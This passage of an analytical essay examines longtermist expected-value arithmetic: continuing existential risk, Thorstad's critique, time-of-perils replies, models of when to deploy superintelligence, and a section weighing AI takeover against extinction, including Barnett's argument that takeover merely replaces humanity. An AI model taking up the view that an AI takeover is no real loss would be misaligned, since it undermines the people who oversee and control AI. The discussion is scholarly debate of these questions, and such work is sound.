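The numbers for space shrink by a larger factor but stay large, because continuing risk limits how long people last, not how many can live at once. Newberry's 10^27 lives in the Solar System become 10^21 at a risk of 1 per cent a century and 4 × 10^19 at 20 per cent. Thorstad generously assumed that people would fill the Solar System from the start. Filling it would take about 1,600 years at three children per woman, and at 20 per cent a century humanity has only a 3 per cent chance of surviving that long. The far edge of the Milky Way is at least 130,000 light years away, so even at the speed of light people would need 1,300 centuries to reach it, and at 1 per cent a century their chance of lasting that long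 is two in a million.

### What one safer century is worth

If humanity gets through this century, it gains the v lives of this century and an expected v(1 − r)/r lives after it, which add up to v/r. Lowering this century's risk by an amount a, and leaving all later risks as they were, is therefore worth

a × v/r.

If each century has v lives and the same existential risk r, an action that lowers the risk in only one century saves an expected v/r lives multiplied by the reduction in risk. Suppose v is 10^10 and an action lowers this century's risk from 20 per cent to 19 per cent. It saves an expected 0.01 × 10^10/0.2 = 5 × 10^8 lives, of which 10^8 are in this century. Multiplying the same percentage point by 10^14 future lives gives 10^12, which is 2,000 times as many.

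If humanity stays on Earth, continuing risk removes most of AI safety's advantage over bednets. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $100 spent on AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10^-12. At a total risk of 20 per cent a century, that saves an expected 0.05 lives, only twice as many as $100 spent on bednets. At 1 per cent, it saves one expected life, or 40 times as many as bednets. With 10^14 expected future lives, it would save 4,000 times as many.

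Under this formula, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 100 times as much to someone who thinks the risk is 0.2 per cent a century as to someone who thinks it is 20 per cent, because the second person expects another catastrophe soon. This is the central point of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Halving a large risk may be about as hard as halving a small one, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of the same proportion. If an action removes a fraction f of the risk, then a = f × r, the r cancels, and the action is worth f × v whatever the risk was. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth v, ten billion lives. So warning that the risk is very high doesn't by itself strengthen the case for reducing it.

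Thorstad checked whether growth in the value of future centuries would make reducing risk much more valuable even when risk is high. If each century's value rises in proportion to the number of centuries from now, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value, compared with a tenth without growth. The same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century's value if value rises with the square of that number, and about 60 times if it rises with the cube. Growth adds far more to the value of the cut when risk is low. At a risk of 0.2 per cent, cubic growth makes cutting the risk by a tenth worth about 75 million times the present century's value.

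### The price of biosecurity

Thorstad also recalculated a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. In 2017 they asked what the world would gain by spending $250 billion on defences against biological catastrophes, if the money removed 1 per cent of the risk of extinction from them. They assumed that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 life-years, based on a population of ten billion lasting a million years, and used three sets of estimates for the risk. The table shows the cost per life-year saved, first by their method and then by Thorstad's, if the spending lowers biological risk only in this century.

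| Risk of extinction from biology, per century | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Thorstad, total risk 20% | Thorstad, total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13–0.50 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |

Two cells in the top row differ from Thorstad's printed figures. He printed $5 where his inputs give $0.50, and $13 where they give $25.

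His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year. Biosecurity beats that nearly everywhere under the original method, but under his method only in the top row at a total risk of 1 per cent.

Much of the change comes from assuming that the protection lasts one century. If the spending lowered biological risk by 1 per cent in *every* future century and the total risk were 1 per cent, the two lower rows would barely differ from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates. Thorstad accepts that new institutions might reduce risk for several centuries but doubts that they, or their successors, would still do so millions of years from now. Even lasting protection achieves little if the world is dangerous enough. For example, cutting a 20 per cent risk to 18 per cent in every century adds only five-ninths of the value of one century.

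A reader replied, in *There's a typo in the title of this post*, that Thorstad had identified disputable factual assumptions, not mistakes in moral mathematics. That seems right, but anyone who multiplies by 10^14 also makes an assumption about r, usually without saying so.

### Racing risk across the galaxy

As people settle space, the number of lives grows but the chance that humanity is still around falls. Tarsney modelled both in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He compared spending $1 million on public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk. He deliberately used low figures for how much the spending would reduce the risk. He assumed that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task for that time. Since $1 million buys two trillionths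 of that labour, it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14. The two options are equally good if the future after those thousand years holds an expected 5 × 10^17 life-years, or 5 × 10^15 lives.

In the model, people eventually spread out from Earth in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they reach supports 300 million of them. The number of settled stars grows as the cube of time. Each year there is a constant chance r of an event that wipes out the difference the money made, such as a catastrophe or the arrival of another civilisation that would have filled the space anyway. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt). While people are still inside the Milky Way, the expected size of the future is proportional to the sum of t^3 × e^(−rt) over all time, which is 6/r^4, so halving the risk makes the future 16 times as large. The options tie when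 r is about 0.0135 per cent a year, or 1.3 per cent a century.

Thorstad thought this rate of settlement was too fast. Migrants usually leave a place once it has become crowded, so he assumed that each new colony would take a thousand years to fill up before anyone moved on to the next star, about five light years away. Settlement then spreads at a twentieth of Tarsney's speed, which reduces the number of stars settled by a given date by a factor of 20^3 = 8,000. The break-even risk falls to about 0.15 per cent a century.

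Both thresholds are far below the 10 to 20 per cent risk that many people estimate for this century. But Tarsney's r is the risk in the period that starts a thousand years from now, and someone could think that period quite safe even if they think this century very dangerous. He chose a constant r partly because he thought any unusual danger would largely be over by then. If each star supported digital minds at Bostrom's density of 10^25, it would be worth about 3 × 10^16 times as much, and both thresholds would be far higher.

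### Will the perils end?

The main reply to Thorstad is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The idea goes back to Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering how to destroy themselves, and some learning restraint in time.

If this is true, surviving this century gives humanity a chance of reaching the safe period. The multiplier for this century's risk is roughly the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries times the expected number of lives in the safe period. The table uses Thorstad's full formula, assuming ten billion lives a century and a 20 per cent risk in each dangerous century.

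| Perils last | Multiplier if risk then falls to 0.1% a century | Multiplier if it falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 8 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^13 |
| 10 centuries | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| 20 centuries | 2 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| 50 centuries | 5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^10 |
| for ever | 5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^10 |

The multiplier returns almost to 10^14 if the danger lasts two centuries, but if it lasts fifty centuries, the multiplier is no higher than if the danger never ended. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

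A short time of perils also removes the odd result. If the perils last two centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about eight times as much when the risk is 20 per cent a century as when it is 2 per cent. If they last twenty centuries, it is worth about a fifth as much at 20 per cent as at 2 per cent.

The risk might fall if humanity matures. Sagan hoped it would become wiser, and Ord thinks it could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as people do when they grow up. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how this would cut risk by a factor of thousands. A government that represents 5 per cent of the world's people already has a twentieth as much reason to avoid extinction as the whole world does, so uniting everyone would make safety at most twenty times as important to it. This probably underestimates the effect of unity, which would also remove some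 of the rivalries that lead countries to build dangerous weapons, but that is far from showing that unity will come soon.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues from economics that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should move workers from producing goods to producing safety. In his 2020 growth model, a society that allocates its resources optimally can drive risk towards zero fast enough to have a real chance of lasting billions of years. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but makes two objections. First, risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists most come from technology, and safety research can create dangers too. A system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth, for example, can also send them towards it. Second, he doubts that societies will allocate resources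 optimally, since each country bears the cost of its own precautions while the whole world shares the benefit.

Others hope that settling space will reduce the risk. A second planet would help protect humanity from asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but by Ord's estimates natural dangers make up less than a thousandth of this century's total risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a hostile AI could control all life on Earth and then fail against a few colonists on Mars. Colonies many light years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but founding them would take millennia, which is too slow to keep the period of high risk short.

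The remaining possibility is that a very capable AI system might manage all the other risks. Thorstad set this aside in the journal paper because it raises too many separate questions. He concluded in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that the arguments which don't appeal to AI are too weak.

### Is a small chance of safety enough?

Thorstad said in a 2022 working paper that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, but in the journal version he calls the arguments for it inconclusive. Richard Yetter Chappell replied, in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), that neither conclusion makes the stakes low, because one credible model with a vast future can outweigh many models without one. The table above supports this. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to the risk falling to 0.01 per cent after two centuries of perils, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20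 per cent for ever, their multiplier is 8.5 × 10^11. That is 17 times what it would be without the 1 per cent chance, but still only about 1/120 of 10^14.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives a similar argument with larger numbers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10 per cent chance that, after avoiding one catastrophe, it gets there before another strikes. Together these reduce the expected number of future lives by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future might contain 10^52 lives. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a civilisation in space doesn't need to last long, since it might create enormous numbers of happy digital minds within a few thousand years. One commenter on the post pointed out that, on this argument, the case for reducing risk depends on AI, or something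 equally powerful, being able to end nearly all other risks. People who doubt that have much less reason to accept the case.

Thorstad replied later that month in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025). He argued that the time of perils combines several claims: risk is startlingly high now, it will drop within a few centuries, it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay down for perhaps a billion years without exception. He saw no reason to start by giving this combination a probability of 1 per cent, or even 10^-15. It is just as easy, he argued, to describe a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and nobody should give that a 1 per cent chance. He also warned that each small probability a longtermist accepts lowers the expected value by orders of magnitude. A longtermist who relies on small probabilities for the time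 of perils, for a huge population and for the right moral theory could run out of orders of magnitude to give up.

Chappell responded that the carols are not remotely as credible as the time of perils, and that the 1 per cent was only an illustration of how expected value works. He seems right about the logic, and Thorstad is right that the answer depends on the probability. For ten billion people on Earth and the two-century version above, the time of perils contributes more expected lives than the constant 20 per cent risk unless its probability is below about one in 1,600. If survivors would go on to fill the Solar System with 10^27 lives, the threshold is about 6 × 10^-17, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify a probability that low.

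N can be large even if risk today is low. If this century is already fairly safe, the first of Thorstad's four claims is false and the multiplier goes up.

### Being unsure about r

Even someone who rejects the time of perils may be uncertain about the constant risk, which raises the expected number. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, contrasts the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year with the view of Yew-Kwang Ng, also an economist, that this is at least ten times too high. With 100 million lives a year, Stern's rate gives a multiplier of 10^11 and a tenth of it gives 10^12. If the two are equally credible, the average is 5.5 × 10^11, which corresponds to a constant risk of 0.018 per cent a year. That is much closer to the lower rate than to the halfway point of 0.055 per cent, because the formula averages 1/r, which is largest when r is small.

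Uncertainty about the risk has much the same effect as a time of perils. If a constant risk per century is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about one in 70,000 at the higher risk and 95 per cent at the lower. Anyone still alive by then could be almost certain that the risk was the lower one. So a person today should expect the risk facing survivors to fall over time, even though it is constant in both cases.

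How much a falling risk enlarges the expected future depends on how fast it falls. One commenter on Chappell's post objected that a 10 per cent credence in the time of perils commits a person to absurdly low risks in distant centuries, then withdrew the objection after realising that if the risk in the Nth century falls only in proportion to 1/N, the expected number of lives is already infinite. This is correct, but the expected number grows extremely slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risk in the Nth century is 1/(N + 4), it is 20 per cent this century, 10 per cent in the sixth and 1 per cent in the 96th. The chance of lasting N centuries is then 4/(N + 4), and ten billion people a century for a billion years gives an expected 6 × 10^11 lives. That is about 15 times the figure for a constant 20 per cent risk, but still far below 10^14. The slow decline would matter much more for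 space settlement, because humanity would have a 0.3 per cent chance of lasting the 1,300 centuries that light needs to reach the far edge of the galaxy.

In Tarsney's model, the value of the future depends on 1/r^4, where r is the annual risk, so a small chance that the risk is much lower can reverse the comparison with public health. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, at which public health is about 3,000 times better than reducing existential risk. If they assign the remaining 1 per cent to a risk of 0.001 per cent a year, reducing existential risk becomes over 300 times better than public health. Tarsney concluded that uncertainty makes the case for longtermism considerably stronger if one maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world the case then depends on very small probabilities of enormous futures.

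## If AI could also prevent other catastrophes, does the number cancel out?

When someone compares AI safety with bednets, the number of future lives, N, multiplies only one side, so a larger N always favours AI safety. Deciding whether to develop AI is different, because AI might prevent some existential catastrophes as well as cause one. If each catastrophe would destroy the same future, N multiplies both the benefit and the harm, so it cancels out.

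Suppose that without AI humanity faces a risk b of existential catastrophe, and that AI would remove this risk but add a risk a. The expected number of future lives is (1 − b) × N without AI and (1 − a) × N with it. Dividing both by N leaves only the chances of survival, so AI is worth developing if a is smaller than b. If a is 5 per cent and b is 2 per cent, developing AI lowers the expected number by 3 per cent of N, which is 3 × 10^12 lives if N is 10^14 and 3 × 10^22 if N is 10^24. AI is not worth developing in either case, because a larger N makes the decision more important but doesn't change which option is better.

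### When to deploy an AI that is dangerous but protective

N also cancels out of a question about timing. In 2021 Binder published a small model of when to deploy a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In the model, deployment may cause an existential catastrophe, but if it goes well it ends all other existential risk. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer but leaves humanity exposed to the other risks.

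Let b be the background risk per year and a(t) the risk of deploying in year t. Humanity survives t years of waiting with probability e^(−bt), so its chance of reaching a long future is

P(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − a(t)).

The expected number of lives is N × P(t). Since N is the same whenever deployment happens, the best date is the one with the highest P(t). One more year of waiting lowers the chance of success by about b × (1 − a) and raises it by however much a falls in that year. If a falls by a constant proportion k each year, the two effects balance when k × a = b × (1 − a), which gives

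a = b/(b + k).

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait to deploy AI until its risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent. If the AI risk starts at 10 per cent, the wait is about 23 years, and it raises the chance of a long future from 90 per cent to 96.7 per cent.

| Background risk per year | Deploy at, if AI risk falls 1% a year | Deploy at, if it falls 10% a year | Deploy at, if it falls 50% a year |
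|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |

Binder noted that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it sees a 1 per cent chance each year of perishing in a nuclear war, it would want to deploy AI at a risk of 9 per cent, although humanity would do best to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent.

The model ignores lives lived before deployment because it assumes the future afterwards is far larger. If N were small, counting those lives could make the threshold depend on N, but only slightly. Suppose only 26 billion people are still to come, as Geruso and Spears project at low fertility. About 135 million of them would be born during each year of waiting, which would lower the threshold only from 0.99 per cent to about 0.94 per cent.

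The answer depends much more on k, the rate at which waiting makes AI safer, and nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, putting all the computing power into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months. If that pace lasted, k would be about 2.9 per year, the threshold would be 0.035 per cent, and an AI risk of 10 per cent would fall to the threshold in about two years.

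In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) thinks delaying AI would barely lower its risk. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, not because anyone paused development. If waiting has no effect at all, k is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 100 per cent, since a background risk that never ends will destroy humanity sooner or later. This result holds only if AI is the only escape from that background risk. If humanity had a 90 per cent chance of outliving its time of perils without AI, it should never accept an AI risk above 10 per cent.

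### Does safety outweigh speed?

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that each century's delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses 10^38 lives, but he concluded that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being should minimise existential risk rather than develop technology as fast as possible. If the future could last T years, a delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of it, while lowering existential risk by x saves a fraction x. The two are equal when d = x × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, so with T at one billion, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. The number of future lives, N, cancels here too, so the result would be the same if the supercluster could hold only a thousand people.

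The calculation leaves out the risk of other catastrophes during the delay. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. Reducing AI risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten years, rather than ten million. If the AI risk is 10 per cent now, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it brings that risk below about 9.1 per cent. Bostrom's advice still holds if "existential risk" includes everything that might go wrong while people wait, but in that case moving faster is sometimes safer.

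Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, made a similar argument about technology in general. They measured outcomes by the probability that civilisation survives, not by the number of lives. Some of the danger comes from living with a technology and builds up over time, which they call state risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has to pass through a stage with a state risk of 0.5 per cent a year, which would last 100 years at the present rate of progress. The chance of getting through it would be e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 50 years and the chance would be 78 per cent. If progress stopped partway, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

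Other danger, called transition risk, comes from developing something new. If the world makes five inventions that each carry a 10 per cent risk, its chance of survival is 59 per cent no matter how fast it makes them, and only giving up some of the inventions would improve its odds.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded in a later version of their paper that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The earlier version includes a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve over time, no matter how fast technology advances. Speeding up technology can then make a catastrophe certain when people might have avoided it. Binder's model makes the same assumption, since its AI gets safer with each year of waiting. Whether faster technological progress reduces risk therefore depends on whether safety comes mainly from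 time or from the progress itself.

Other recent models of AI risk also don't use N. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if AI companies go at full speed and 8 per cent if they put safety research first, but under the safety policy customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not weigh the risk against the lost services. That would require a value for survival, though almost any value would favour the safety policy. Even with only 26 billion future lives, cutting the risk by 67 percentage points saves about 17 billion in expectation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) works out how much extinction risk a planner would accept in return for growth from AI. The answer depends on the growth rate, how fast extra consumption loses its value and how much the planner discounts the future.

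In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a preface to the forum version, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but had set this aside and might never do it.

### If only AI can reach the larger future

N cancels only if every future that avoids an existential catastrophe is worth about the same. *Against Maxipok*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls this assumption Dichotomy, meaning that futures cluster into very good ones and very bad ones whatever we do. The essay argues against Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which holds that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of people who care equally about all generations. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this exclusive focus makes sense only if Dichotomy is true, and that many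 actions can change the long-term future in other ways.

The report *better futures* multiplies the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future by the share of the best possible value that humanity then achieves. If, for illustration, the chance is 99 per cent and the share is 1 per cent, the risk of a worthless future reduces expected value by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent of the best possible value. Falling short after surviving reduces it by 0.99 × 0.99, or 98 per cent, almost 10,000 times as much.

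The futures with and without AI could differ in the same way. Suppose humanity could expect N0 future lives if it never developed advanced AI and N1 if it developed AI successfully. If it had to choose now or never, developing AI would give more expected lives as long as (1 − a) × N1 is greater than N0, so the largest acceptable risk is

a = 1 − N0/N1.

| Lives without AI | Lives with AI | Largest acceptable risk, now or never |
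|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2 × 10^14 | 50% |
| 10^12 | 10^13 | 90% |
| 10^14 | 10^16 | 99% |
| 10^14 | 10^27 | all but one chance in ten trillion |

The pairings are invented, though most of the numbers match published estimates. The last row compares a million years on Earth with a full Solar System. The second row uses Thorstad's totals for people who stay on Earth at a continuing risk of 1 per cent and of 0.1 per cent a century. An AI that lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would be worth a 90 per cent chance of extinction, if the only choice were to build it now or never.

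People hardly ever have to choose between deploying AI now and never deploying it. If they can also deploy it later, the comparison is between the values of e^(−bt) × (1 − a(t)) × N1 at different dates, and N0 no longer appears. N1 is the same for every date, so it cancels, and the threshold is Binder's figure of about 1 per cent even if N1 is 10^27. A vast future is therefore a reason not to give up on AI permanently, without being a reason to deploy it this year.

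The gap is just as wide if AI only halves the background risk, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year. With the same number of people alive at any time, this doubles the average length of the future, so someone who had to deploy AI now or never should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. If they could wait while the AI risk fell by 10 per cent a year, they should deploy once it reached about 0.5 per cent.

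Real decisions may fall in between, because a pause might become permanent. If N0 is tiny compared with N1, getting stuck without AI is nearly as bad as extinction, so the yearly chance of it adds to the background risk. If that chance is 0.5 per cent a year and the other figures are Binder's, the threshold rises from 1 per cent to 0.6/10.6, or about 5.7 per cent. If the future without AI would be just as large, the chance of getting stuck does not raise the threshold.

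This case depends on how much of the future people could reach without advanced AI. They may be able to settle very little of other galaxies, since machines would have to build the settlements there unsupervised. It is much less clear that settling the Solar System requires advanced AI, since people could still build habitats slowly with ordinary technology if they survived long enough and wanted to.

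### Extinction against a disaster that people survive

N also does not cancel out when AI could kill everyone but the disaster it prevents would leave survivors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developing AI adds a 1 per cent risk of extinction and removes a 5 per cent risk of a disaster, such as a pandemic, that would kill 90 per cent of people. Suppose also that the survivors would rebuild and the population would return to what it would have been without the disaster.

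With eight billion people alive, extinction costs 8 billion + N lives and the disaster costs 7.2 billion. The two risks are equally bad when

0.01 × (8 billion + N) = 0.05 × 7.2 billion,

which gives a break-even number of N = 28 billion. If fewer future lives are at stake, AI does more good than harm. With 26 billion, it saves an expected 360 million lives and costs 340 million. With 10^14, the extinction risk costs a trillion expected lives, nearly 2,800 times what AI saves. Almost every published estimate of N is above the break-even number. The exceptions are the demographers' projections for low fertility.

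This leaves out the children who would have been born while the population recovered. Each billion missing births raises the break-even number by five billion, because the disaster is five times as likely as the extinction. If the recovery took centuries and 18 billion fewer children were born, the break-even number would be 118 billion.

Whether the survivors recover at all matters even more. If the disaster has a chance c of eventually causing them to die out, it also prevents c × N future lives on average.

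| Chance that survivors die out | Break-even N |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 billion |
| 10% | 56 billion |
| 19% | 560 billion |
| 20% or more | none; AI does more good at every N |

If c is 20 per cent, the 5 per cent risk of disaster includes a 1 per cent risk of extinction, equal to the risk from AI. N then multiplies the same probability on both sides and cancels, so only the present deaths favour AI. When N is very large, the comparison depends almost entirely on whether c is above or below 20 per cent.

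Something similar happens if the population survives but never grows back, as in Alexandrie and Eden's model of fixed family size. Preventing the disaster is then worth 4.5 times as much as preventing the extinction risk, at every N. So the figure of 28 billion depends on a full and fairly quick recovery, the part of the example for which we have the least historical evidence.

### What a count of lives does with takeover

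An AI takeover may not reduce N, because the AI might settle other star systems with workers of its own. Greaves and MacAskill explain that more resources help with almost any goal, from building the grandest temples to making paperclips, and that a large workforce helps to gather and use them. They say the same of a dictator who uses AI to take over the world and later hands power to it. If only the number of lives counts, nothing is lost in such futures, and the number may even rise.

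Barnett objects to slowing AI on the grounds that an AI takeover would be a "catastrophe of replacement". An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth for good, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably go on to build their own civilisation. He argues that killing eight billion people would be a terrible disaster but would not mean the loss of 10^23 future lives, so Bostrom's reason for putting safety first doesn't apply.

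This follows only if lives under AI rule would be about as good as the lives they replaced. Let w be the value of an average life after a takeover, where an average life in a future that humans control counts as 1. Suppose AI brings a 10 per cent risk of takeover and removes a 3 per cent risk of extinction, and that the future contains N lives whether humans or AI control it. The expected value of the future is then 0.97 × N without AI and (0.9 + 0.1 × w) × N with it.

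| Value of a life after takeover (w) | Effect of developing AI, as a share of N |
|---|---|
| −1 | −17% |
| 0 | −7% |
| 0.5 | −2% |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | +3% |

The number of future lives, N, cancels again, and whether AI is worth developing depends only on w, the value of a future after an AI takeover relative to one under human control. At w = 0, a takeover is as bad as extinction. At w = 1, it causes no long-run loss, which is roughly Barnett's position. Below 0, it is worse than extinction, and a larger future makes it worse still.

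People disagree about w. Some think AI systems would lack consciousness, which would make w zero however many there were. Barnett thinks this is a confusion, because nothing suggests that only biological brains can have moral value. He adds that even if it were right, one would still have to show that delaying AI changes who controls the distant future, not just when control changes. One commenter on his essay guessed, with little confidence, that an AI that wiped people out would be worse at turning resources into anything the commenter valued. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also says a takeover would probably make the future much less good even if humans survived.

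Greaves and MacAskill also make a judgement of this kind in their estimate for AI safety spending. They counted each AI catastrophe averted as saving all N lives, which sets w at zero or below. If some of those catastrophes were takeovers with w at 0.5, averting one of these would be worth half as much. At N = 10^14, $100 spent on AI safety would then save between 50 and 100 lives, still far more than the same money spent on bednets.

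The two futures may also contain different numbers of lives. Suppose humans would fill the Solar System with 10^27 biological people and AI systems would fill it with 10^30 digital minds, as in Newberry's two scenarios. With the same risks as in the table, developing AI would come out ahead if each AI life were worth even a thousandth of a human one. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say either that w is almost exactly zero or negative, or that a human-led future would contain as many digital minds.

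People who use the largest estimates can give the second reply, since nearly all of Bostrom's 10^58 lives are digital minds in a future that is supposed to go well. But they can't also say that digital lives count for nothing, so they need another reason to treat a takeover as the loss of everything. They could argue that humans would try to make digital minds conscious and happy, while an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to. Whether that is true depends on what the AI would want and how it would design its workers, and the number of possible workers is not evidence about either.

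## If AI's benefits go to people alive now, at what number does the verdict change?

The number of future lives, N, cancels when AI could both cause and prevent the loss of the same future. It doesn't cancel when AI's benefit is longer and better lives for the roughly 8.2 billion people alive now, because their number doesn't depend on the size of the future. That benefit can justify a large risk of extinction if N is small, but it hardly counts if N is large. The verdict changes over a fairly narrow range, between about 10^10 and 10^13 future lives.

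### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom has published several of the largest estimates of the number of future lives, but his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence counts only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and the paper compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

He assumed that the average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, he supposed, new medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07 per cent a year. Someone who faced that risk for ever would live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. Suppose the launch also has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

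(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 per cent.

The cut-off is lower on less generous assumptions. If AI added only 20 years to the 40 people have left, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It also falls if people care less about years further in the future. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom used a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, 40 years are worth about 18 of today's years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the cut-off is 44 per cent. He also allowed for people valuing each extra year less the more years they already have. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. On his middle estimate of this effect, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, so the cut-off without discounting is 93 per cent.

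Bostrom noted that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then be slightly better than no launch. The 246 million survivors would live 344 billion years between them, compared with 328 billion if all 8.2 billion people lived another 40. Most people would find that launch monstrous. The original gamble has the same expected total of life-years, but it gives everyone the same chance of a long life, and nobody dies so that others can have one.

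### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objected that Bostrom had left out future generations, a concern that Bostrom's earlier work made famous. Bostrom had openly acknowledged the omission, but Häggström argued that researchers are responsible for which question they choose to publish first, especially if policymakers might act on the answer.

His second objection is that the calculation counts years of well-being instead of what people want. He guessed that ordinary people would not accept a 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. The objection matters here because many living people care about what happens after they die. Someone who would give up a few years of life so that humanity could continue gives N some weight, even if no future person's interests count directly.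 Bostrom thought that people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, roughly balances their concern for their parents, which favours speed, but this covers only relatives who are already alive.

Häggström also thought that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He accepted that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. A result about average life expectancy doesn't address consent, since a patient can refuse an operation that a doctor has good reason to recommend.

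Other readers questioned the list of outcomes. The calculation includes a long life, an ordinary life and an early death, but AI could also trap people in lives worse than death. If a failed launch gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the cut-off would fall from 97 to 49 per cent. Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom recognised could change his conclusions. He wrote that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. He tested what happens if death rates fall sharply before the launch but didn't estimate how likely that is.

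In discussion, he replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and was working out what follows from one part of a more plausible mixture of views. Arithmetic can show how adding future people changes his calculation, though how to weigh the different parts is a question about values.

### Adding future people

Suppose that, if humanity avoids catastrophe, the future holds N more lives of 100 years each. Suppose also that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching that future without AI, and that a successful launch would make it certain. These assumptions are invented for illustration. With P for the 8.2 billion people alive now, never launching gives 40P + 80N expected life-years, and launching gives (1 − x) × (1,400P + 100N). The two are equal when

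x = 1 − (40P + 80N)/(1,400P + 100N).

The table shows the highest acceptable risk for several values of N. The other two columns use 50 and 99 per cent instead of 80.

| Future lives (N) | Acceptable risk if the chance without AI is 50% | If it is 80% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 10^10 | 93% | 91% | 89% |
| 3 × 10^10 | 87% | 81% | 77% |
| 10^11 | 75% | 61% | 52% |
| 10^12 | 55% | 28% | 11% |
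| 10^13 | 51% | 21% | 2% |
| 10^14 | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 10^24 | 50% | 20% | 1% |

Only the gains to living people matter at the top of the table, but by the bottom they no longer make a difference, and AI is worth launching only if it removes more risk than it adds. The change is centred on about 115 billion future lives, because that many lives would contain as many life-years as 8.2 billion people living for 1,400 years each.

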